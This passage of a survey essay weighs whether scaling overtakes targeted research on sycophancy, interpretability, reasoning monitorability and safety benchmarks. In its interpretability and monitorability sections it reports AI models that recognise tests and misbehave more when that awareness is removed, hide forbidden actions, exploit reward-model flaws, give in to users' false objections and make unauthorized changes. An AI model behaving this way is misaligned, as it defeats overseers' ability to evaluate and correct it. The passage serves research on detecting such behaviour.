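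The two studies applied pressure at different points, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Yao's team that post-training made models give in. A firmer answer protects a model much more when the wrong claim comes with the question than when the user objects afterward, because many post-trained models give in to objections. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in longer conversations and also found that post-training for alignment increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning reduced it.

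### Remedies for sycophancy

The remedy from Wei and colleagues took little compute. They turned labeled sentences from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, for example that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. To each claim they added an invented person who agreed or disagreed at random, so the person's opinion did not help predict the right answer. They removed claims the model could not judge by itself, since it could learn only to guess at those. Training PaLM's largest instruction-tuned version on this data took six hours on 512 chips.

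After this training, all but the smallest model rejected the false sums almost perfectly whatever the user believed, although the training data contained no arithmetic. The smallest model began agreeing with every false sum, perhaps because it had never been able to distinguish true claims from false ones reliably. On questions of opinion, agreement with the user fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, much less than scale and instruction tuning had increased it.

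Other researchers subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the reward during training or change the prompt. Hong and colleagues had the model adopt a third-person perspective, which reduced sycophancy in debates by up to 63.8%.

Scale alone did not remove sycophancy, and adding targeted training has reduced it but not eliminated it. The agents that damaged correct work after users falsely called it wrong are a recent example of the sycophancy that remains. De Marez and colleagues also point out that training a model to be less overconfident could make it easier to talk out of a correct answer, because much of its resistance to pressure comes from strongly favoring its preferred answer over the alternatives. Nobody has yet shown whether this happens in practice.

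## Interpretability: taking networks apart or training models to describe them

Tests of honesty judge a model by its answers, so they can miss things it represents internally but never writes. Interpretability researchers look for these things inside the network. Many have spent years trying to break a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. A rival approach is to train a language model to describe the activity in words. It is not yet clear which approach will prevail, but by December 2026 the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both turned from full reverse-engineering to more immediate goals.

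### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping patterns.

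A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate these patterns. It converts an activation $h$ into a longer list of strengths $f_i$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, or pattern across the activation's numbers. Researchers call such a direction a feature, and hope that each one corresponds to a single concept. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out, a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons. Training minimizes

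$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the features in use and charges $\lambda$ for each. (Some versions penalize the sum of the strengths or fix the number of active features.)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4.1), and $\lambda$ is 0.1. With the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder can rebuild the activation perfectly, with a penalty of 0.2 for using two features. If it also has the feature (0.6, 0.8), it can use that one alone, at a strength of 5.08, to get about (3.05, 4.06). The squared error is then about 0.004 and the total loss about 0.104. Training favors this solution because its loss is lower, so the autoencoder discards the small remainder, even if the remainder matters for some task.

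After the features are found, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate each one most strongly and guesses what it represents.

Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations in one layer of a language model with an autoencoder's reconstructions, which omit part of the original, usually leaves the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the conversion to compute was hard to do properly and that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors.

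### A simpler method detects harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team tested how useful sparse autoencoders were by comparing them with linear probes at detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. A linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results.

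The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to make the model comply. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

The linear probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. A classifier based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that combined about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but worse than the linear probe on new ones. The team had predicted that the autoencoder features would do better on new prompts, because a classifier limited to a few clean concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental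 patterns.

Training the autoencoder further on chat text closed only about half the gap. The researchers also gave a linear probe the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The probe's performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

A single task can't settle whether a general tool is useful, and Smith and colleagues suggested that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might do worse. They were more worried by how many other studies had found the same thing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two approaches on many datasets. Autoencoders sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a mix of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. *takeaways from our recent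 work on sae probing* describes repeatedly finding promising results that disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong simple method to compare against.

As with meta-learning and the ordinary image classifier, a simpler method weakened the case for a more complex one, and both were tested on the same model. Scale may have contributed indirectly if larger models represent concepts such as harmful intent more clearly, but these experiments did not test that.

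### What the method is still good for

Earlier studies reported successes with sparse autoencoders, such as removing bias from a classifier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* objects that each of these studies examined a single example in detail and that their comparisons varied in rigor. An Anthropic study found that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, where the evidence may be spread throughout a prompt.

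The better defense of autoencoders is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labeled examples of its target. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones almost by itself, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this flaw before the comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from what the autoencoder had revealed. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* showed that simpler methods can find such flaws too.

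The DeepMind team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept using them as a tool. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explained the wider change of direction. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error for a given number of active features, without knowing how low the error had to be for the method to be useful. They now wanted to measure progress on concrete tasks and try the simplest methods first.

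Their main example came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior in some safety tests but had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers computed the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts, then subtracted that difference to make the model less aware that it was being tested. Misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, despite years of work on them.

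The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging interpretability by such tasks selects for whatever beats the simple methods, which may not be what improves understanding. This is a fair warning about research with distant goals, but it leaves open how researchers who rely on reconstruction error would know they were getting closer to understanding.

Others think the field gave up on full understanding too early because it had misdiagnosed the problem. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable without an autoencoder. Cammarata returned to the image model that had helped convince researchers of superposition, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer had seemed interpretable. Architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to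 help deep layers learn made 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, readability was an incidental benefit of better architecture. A second Goodfire post reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders can't tell whether the findings apply to leading companies' models, because their designs are secret.

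### Training a model to read activations

Language models can describe their own activations to a small extent without being trained to do so. For example, they can sometimes name a concept that researchers have inserted into those activations. Dedicated training makes them much better at this.

To train a model to describe activations, researchers usually start with activations whose content they already know. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes LatentQA, in which researchers collect activations together with questions and correct answers, for example about a persona the model was told to adopt. They then train a second model to answer the questions from the activations.

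*Activation Oracles* (2025) extended this training to other tasks, such as recovering the text just before or after an activation. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. Its prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations to the oracle's internal representations of these tokens. In the main tests, the oracle has to report information that does not appear in the text, such as a secret that the other model learned in fine-tuning. Oracles recovered some of these secrets, although their training had not included such tasks.

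An oracle can answer correctly without reading the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model could solve the existing tests from the conversation's text alone, according to the summary in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The describing models' reports also often reflected their own knowledge, which may differ from that of the model being described. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines the opposite error, in which fine-tuned oracles fail to report particular concepts even when the activation contains them.

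*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested ways to judge when to trust an oracle's answer, using four oracles on models fine-tuned to know a secret word without ever writing it. When the oracle had to answer freely, the best guide was how often its answers agreed across 20 tries. The probability of a single answer, once adjusted using some labeled examples, worked as well and required asking only once. When an auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best.

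### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

Researchers rarely know what an activation really contains, which limits the training data for oracles. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this problem at Anthropic by training two copies of a model together. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes

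$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

A sparse autoencoder minimizes the same reconstruction error, but uses a list of features instead of a few hundred words of text. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by giving more reward to descriptions that allow a better reconstruction.

The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model. The reconstructions then explained 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers checked the finished system for a private code by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information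 was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a planned "rabbit". The team edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the poem in "mouse" or "house", so the description had captured something that affected the output.

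Another test looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being evaluated. The descriptions showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these 10, Claude never mentioned the suspicion in writing. The signs also appeared in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. The percentages are useful only for comparison. On one blackmail test, the method detected less suspicion than Claude had openly expressed, partly because the team sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript.

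The most direct comparison with sparse autoencoders was an audit of a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic had trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit these flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover why the model behaved this way. Agents with the verbalizer could find the cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. But when agents could search only the pretraining data, they found the invented documents almost immediately and gained nothing from the verbalizer.

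The verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have recalled the documents from its own parameters. That would be a flaw in a scientific test of activation reading, but it matters less to an auditor, who learns what the model knows either way. The result also depended on the layer the team chose, since a verbalizer trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

The verbalizer's main weakness is that it often makes false claims. Given a text on Korean history, for example, it named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Such errors did not become rarer with training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. These findings concern claims about the text, which researchers can check. Nobody has a comparable way to check claims about the model's internal reasoning.

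Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In another case, Claude ignored a calculator's wrong result, and the team confirmed their hypothesis about why with a method built on sparse autoencoder features.

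### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. Translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

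The shift came partly because AI systems now misbehave in ways that need investigation, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and a rough description may be enough for that.

Scale has only partly overtaken the program of taking networks apart. The new tools depend on the general language skills that pretraining provides, and they may improve as models do. But interpretability researchers had to design and train them for the purpose. The tools also reveal little about how a network computes its answers, which was the original question.

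### Reasoning that people can read

Reasoning models made it much easier for safety researchers to see what a model is doing. Developers trained these models to write out their work because doing so improved their answers. Since the models had learned to write from human text, people and other AI systems could mostly follow the reasoning, and sometimes catch a plan to cheat before the model acted on it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) takes its title from the idea that this benefit can arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

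OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehavior far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, so giving a model more computation per answer can make it both more capable and easier to oversee.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organizations, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and warned early that it might not last. A model needs to write down only the intermediate steps it can't do internally. As it becomes more capable, it can skip more of them, much as a good student stops writing out simple multiplications. The written record can therefore become less informative even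 if the model isn't deceiving anyone.

This now seems to be happening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI lists continued scaling among the changes researchers fear could make reasoning harder to monitor.

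Scaling thus provided an incidental safety benefit that further scaling may remove. Tools that read activations could replace some of that benefit, but they require much more compute. Anthropic's verbalizer writes about 500 tokens to describe the activation at a single token, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

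## What the cases share, where they differ, and what lasted

Competitive programming comes closest to a complete takeover by general models. In each of the other six cases, scale took over at most part of the research program.

| Case | What researchers engineered | What overtook it | Was that incidental? | What remained unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning | Meta-learning algorithms | An ordinary classifier on the image tests, GPT-3 on the wider goal | Yes, for GPT-3 | Learning from little data overall |
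| Competitive programming | Mass sampling with hand-built selection | Reasoning models such as o3 | No | Choosing among a weaker model's answers |
| Specialized models | Models for finance, medicine, proteins and tables | General models, mainly in finance and medicine | Probably | Protein structures, large tables of numbers |
| Image recognition | Robustness techniques, adversarial training | CLIP, for natural shifts only | Largely | Deliberate attacks |
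| Human values | Reward inference, side-effect penalties | Language models, for knowledge of what people want | Yes | Acting on that knowledge |
| Honesty | Training against myths, guessing and flattery | Nothing, though pretraining produced calibration | Calibration only | Guessing, giving in to users |
| Interpretability | Sparse autoencoders | Simple probes and trained describers, in part | No, except for readable reasoning | How a network computes its answers |

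### Four explanations

Seven hand-picked cases can't establish why scale wins, but they can rule out an explanation that is supposed to cover everything.

Perhaps scale overtakes targeted research when general training data already contain the skill. This fits few-shot learning, since ordinary text provides practice at it. It would also explain why scale succeeded on medical exams but not on protein structures. It does not fit TruthfulQA, because the web contains both the facts and the myths, and larger versions of GPT-3 repeated more of the myths.

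Automatic checking explains the progress in programming well, but it doesn't explain two other cases. Progress in adversarial robustness has been slow even though robustness is just as easy to check, and GPT-3 learned to use examples in its prompt without any check.

An automatic check can also distort what it measures. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how machine translation researchers began training systems directly on BLEU, a score based on the short phrases a translation shares with human ones. Researchers soon noticed that BLEU might favor systems that built translations from phrases.

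The presence of an adversary searching for failures doesn't explain every case where scale fell short. It may explain the results in image recognition, where CLIP coped with new kinds of photographs but remained easy to attack. But the office agents made unauthorized changes when nobody was attacking them, and language models fail at protein structures without any adversary.

The distinction between knowledge and propensity fits the values case best, because models learned what people object to and sometimes did it anyway. Protein structure is again the counterexample, because general models lack the knowledge. Propensities can also improve without anyone targeting them, as when o3 began checking its own programs, though the same kind of training can encourage cheating.

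The explanations account for the cases better together than separately. Scale did best where ordinary data contained the skill, nobody was searching for failures, and knowing the answer was enough. In programming, automatic checking made up for a base model that could solve very few contest problems. These explanations were chosen after the cases were known, so their good fit is weak evidence until they correctly predict a new case.

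### What lasted of the specialized work

Language researchers had been through something similar before. In 2005, Franz Och of Google showed a room of translation researchers that quality kept rising as his team added text, up to well over a trillion words. Saphra and colleagues, one of whom was there, recall that people left wondering whether their dissertations still mattered. Researchers went on using grammar and meaning to improve translation where data were scarce, and Google tested the promising methods at full scale. None of those methods lasted, and Google's system was still looking up phrases in a table when neural networks replaced it. The collections of translated text, the work on evaluation and the efficient software lasted longer.

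Researchers do sometimes find a second use for an algorithm. A standard transformer processes each new token by attending to all the earlier text, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) limits how far back the model can attend and trains it on the document as it processes the text, so that its parameters store information from beyond that limit. These updates form an inner loop like MAML's. During pretraining, an outer loop adjusts the starting parameters to reduce the error that remains after the updates.

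In a toy version, training on the document hardly helped without the outer loop but nearly matched a standard transformer with it. At 3 billion parameters, the full method's performance kept up with a standard transformer's as documents grew longer, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) uses the same pair of loops to combine several attempts at a problem into one answer. These are research systems, and it is unclear whether leading companies use anything similar.

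Saphra and colleagues credit machine translation with innovations including the transformer, so a targeted program helped produce the general method that overtook so many others. In an oral history by Quanta Magazine (2025), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick recalls one of the transformer's inventors stressing, almost as a provocation, that the design used no insights from linguistics.

A dataset can stay useful after it becomes too easy to serve as a benchmark. By 2022, methods were so close to perfect on Omniglot that *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) offered a harder replacement. Yet researchers studying in-context learning kept using Omniglot because its many small categories let them control exactly how often a model sees each one.

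*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) used Omniglot to study networks that run the same block of layers several times. As in earlier Omniglot experiments, the networks could memorize labels or copy them from the input. The looped network kept more of its ability to learn from context and memorized less than an ordinary 12-layer network, a difference that would not have shown up on a leaderboard where everyone scores nearly 100%.

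Concepts may last longest, since a name for a failure doesn't depend on any particular kind of model. Amodei's team included reward hacking in its 2016 list of problems, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures it in AI agents by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Taori's team defined effective robustness before CLIP existed, and it turned out to be the right way to describe what was new about CLIP.

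Specialized work most often provides a temporary lead, as BloombergGPT and o1-ioi's selection procedure did. Even a short lead can be worthwhile if someone needs the result now.

The advantage of having more computers can be temporary too. Large commercial systems dominated translation into English for several years after Och's talk. But in 2013 an academic group with modest hardware clearly won the annual comparison, mainly because of KenLM, a very efficient program for running the language models of the time.

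### How researchers saw the change

Few language researchers expected scale to be enough. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could exist this century, would practically solve every important problem in the field. Respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement.

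About half of respondents thought solving some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure (50%) or strong assumptions designed by experts (51%). And 61% expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw clearly on linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, who thought even the leading systems of 2022 drew very little on those fields.

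The survey results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible, and 58% of the respondents were in the United States. ChatGPT came out five months later, but its release didn't show that the 17% who agreed with the statement were right. The statement covers every important problem and only techniques that existed at the time, and developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The expectation that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary looks weaker now.

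For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Many described a cycle in which a new method appears, everyone applies it to every available task, and then everyone looks for its flaws and for something better. Some saw scaling as the easy part of this cycle and a reliable method for anyone with the hardware. A minority disagreed, saying that outsiders underestimated the engineering and that the newest models were doing things nobody had predicted.

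Some interviewees said that classification, or even the whole field, had been "solved". When Gururaja and colleagues asked what this meant, most narrowed the claim, saying that benchmarks can be solved but problems rarely or never can. One remembered the field working to improve its results on part-of-speech tagging for about 20 years, while newer benchmarks were solved within a few years or even months.

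The interviews also give a reason not to treat a method's survival as proof of its merit. Researchers tend to use whatever the popular software makes easy, so a method that needs its own code starts at a disadvantage. In 2021, almost 47% of papers in the field's main archive cited a single model, BERT.

Quanta interviewed 19 people, who described the change in more personal terms. Christopher Callison-Burch tried GPT-3 on his former students' dissertation topics and thought he could reproduce five years of work in a month. Christopher Potts tried to show his group that GPT-3 was a party trick, but had to tell them it was not. Iz Beltagy said many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day when ChatGPT came out. Thomas McCoy said rivals often make a single project obsolete, but ChatGPT made entire types of research obsolete.

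A research program can also end because the field turns to other questions, even if its own hasn't been completely answered. Potts used to work on sentiment classification, which means deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion. He says the field now concentrates on generating language, and his old question has become peripheral.

Anna Rogers does not think language is solved, so she says she has no reason to be upset. Kalika Bali points to work that English-centered models left undone. After ChatGPT appeared, a popular plan in India was to have a model work in English and translate the results, but a math problem about dividing a key lime pie makes little sense to most people there, even in perfect Hindi.

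These are memories recorded years later, by people who mostly stayed in research. Gururaja and colleagues likewise interviewed only people with at least three publications, so their study leaves out researchers whose topic disappeared before they had published much.

### Does scale deserve the credit?

The main objection to this pattern is that people credit scale with improvements that came from better data, algorithms and post-training. Researchers measure such improvements by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that pretraining became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. On that estimate, much of the progress that looks like the effect of bigger computers came from better methods.

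In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of algorithmic progress by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time. They found that most had each saved less than half the compute. By contrast, the benefit of switching from LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, to transformers grew with compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one.

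A short calculation shows why. Suppose the avoidable error falls with compute $C$ as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and as $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one. To match what the old method achieves with compute $C$, the new method needs only $C/f(C)$, where

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the two slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the new method saves the same factor at every size. If $\beta$ is larger, the saving grows with size. With $\alpha/\beta = 0.8$, for example, a 100,000-fold increase in compute makes the saving ten times as large.

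Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from two changes, the transformer and a later decision to train on more text for each parameter. Both help more at larger scale, so their contribution can't be cleanly separated from that of compute. The transformer would have been a modest improvement without the added compute, but reaching the same performance without it would have required hundreds of times as much compute.

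The extrapolation is very long, since their largest model had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. The 2024 estimate had also found that changes in slope hardly mattered. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress favored large models but suggests that the causation may be reversed, with researchers developing algorithms that favored large models because they were scaling up.

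Data may matter more than either. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of seven model designs and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains did not simply multiply, as moving from the oldest design and dataset to the newest made training about 15 times as efficient over the whole period, or 1.57 times per year.

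Patel and Han warn against dismissing the work on model design, because much of it went into making huge training runs possible. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text. They tested models on fairly easy questions, mostly multiple choice, and models trained on other data might do better on harder tests.

Estimates of the overall pace differ greatly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) bases its estimate on the falling price of running openly available models, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses many benchmarks merged into one scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model is falling. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess.

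| Source | What it estimates | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small-scale pretraining, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | about 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training the most efficient models | 9× (3–40×) |
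| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing model | 60× |

Even the two figures of about 3× agree partly by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that one concerns the cost of training a model and the other the cost of running it. The largest gap in the evidence is post-training, because companies publish too little about how much compute they use for it. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

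The objection is right that data, network design or post-training accounted for much of CLIP's robustness, GPT-3's in-context learning and the later gains on TruthfulQA. The cause matters less to the researchers who were overtaken. A meta-learning specialist in 2020 faced the same competitor whether its success came from OpenAI's hardware or its data. The cause matters more to someone who plans to wait for larger computers to solve a problem, because several of these improvements also required people to choose better data or design better training.

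## Forecasting which safety problems scale will solve

Waiting for larger models makes sense only for problems that scale will solve. Researchers have tried to identify these problems by comparing existing models to see whether the more capable ones are also safer, measuring how the effort of fixing a problem grows with model size, and extending trends into the future. None of these methods has a long record, but each has produced numbers that later evidence can test.

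### Ranking models by capability and by safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability under another name. They checked this in three steps:

1. They put the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks into a table, the benchmark matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
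2. They calculated the first principal component, which gives each benchmark a weight so that the models' weighted totals spread out as much as possible. A model's total is its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by safety score, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. They call this the capabilities correlation.

If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $m$ models without ties, the Spearman correlation is

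$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table applies the method to five invented models.

| Model | Math | Knowledge | Capability score | Rejects myths | Resists flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −2.0 | 35 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.5 | 42 | 90 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 0.5 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 55 | 55 |
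| E | 60 | 80 | 2.0 | 71 | 40 |

Model C is average in math, so its rescaled math score is 0. Its knowledge score is 10 points above the average, or 0.71 standard deviations. With only two benchmarks that correlate positively, the principal component gives each a weight of 0.71, so C's capability score is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. The myth test ranks the models in the same order as capability except that C and D are swapped, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. On the flattery test, they add up to 36 and the correlation is −0.8.

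For language models, Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks and reported their main results for 26 chat models. The principal component captured about 71% of the variation in the capability scores. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the researchers counted correlations below 40% as low. They reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

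| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | choosing the truth over a popular myth | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that a judge model rates highly | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting prompts meant to get around safeguards | −31% |
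| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined correlated highly with capability. On this evidence, scale should improve scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, leave jailbreaks unsolved and make sycophancy worse. The ethics results fit the earlier distinction between knowledge and propensity. Ren and colleagues also suggest this distinction, but warn against using it to predict a correlation that nobody has measured.

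A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between scores. If the best and worst models are one point apart, the correlation can still be perfect, even though scale has hardly improved anything. A reader raised a related point about *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that accompanied the paper, and one of the researchers agreed that the spread of scores matters too.

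### How the choice of metric changes the forecast

Whether we should expect scale to solve calibration depends on how we measure it. Ren and colleagues found that language models' Brier scores had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while their calibration error had a correlation of only 20%. Both measures use the same answers and stated confidence.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The full version adds up such differences over all possible answers.) If $c$ is the confidence and $p_c$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the score splits into two parts:

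$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(p_c - c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p_c(1-p_c)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time has zero calibration error, but its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4, so its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is always 100% confident and is right 95% of the time is overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.0025, but its refinement term is only 0.0475, so its Brier score is 0.05. Lower is better, so the overconfident model scores much better than the perfectly calibrated one. Someone who tracked Brier scores would conclude that scale was fixing overconfidence when it was mainly making models more accurate.

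Image recognition has a similar split between natural shifts and deliberate attacks. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that earlier classifiers found difficult, and accuracy on it had a 98% correlation with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. For robustness to a standard adversarial attack, the correlation was −42%. But all the models in this comparison had undergone adversarial training, so the negative figure probably reflects the ordinary accuracy lost to the defense more than the effect of making general models larger.

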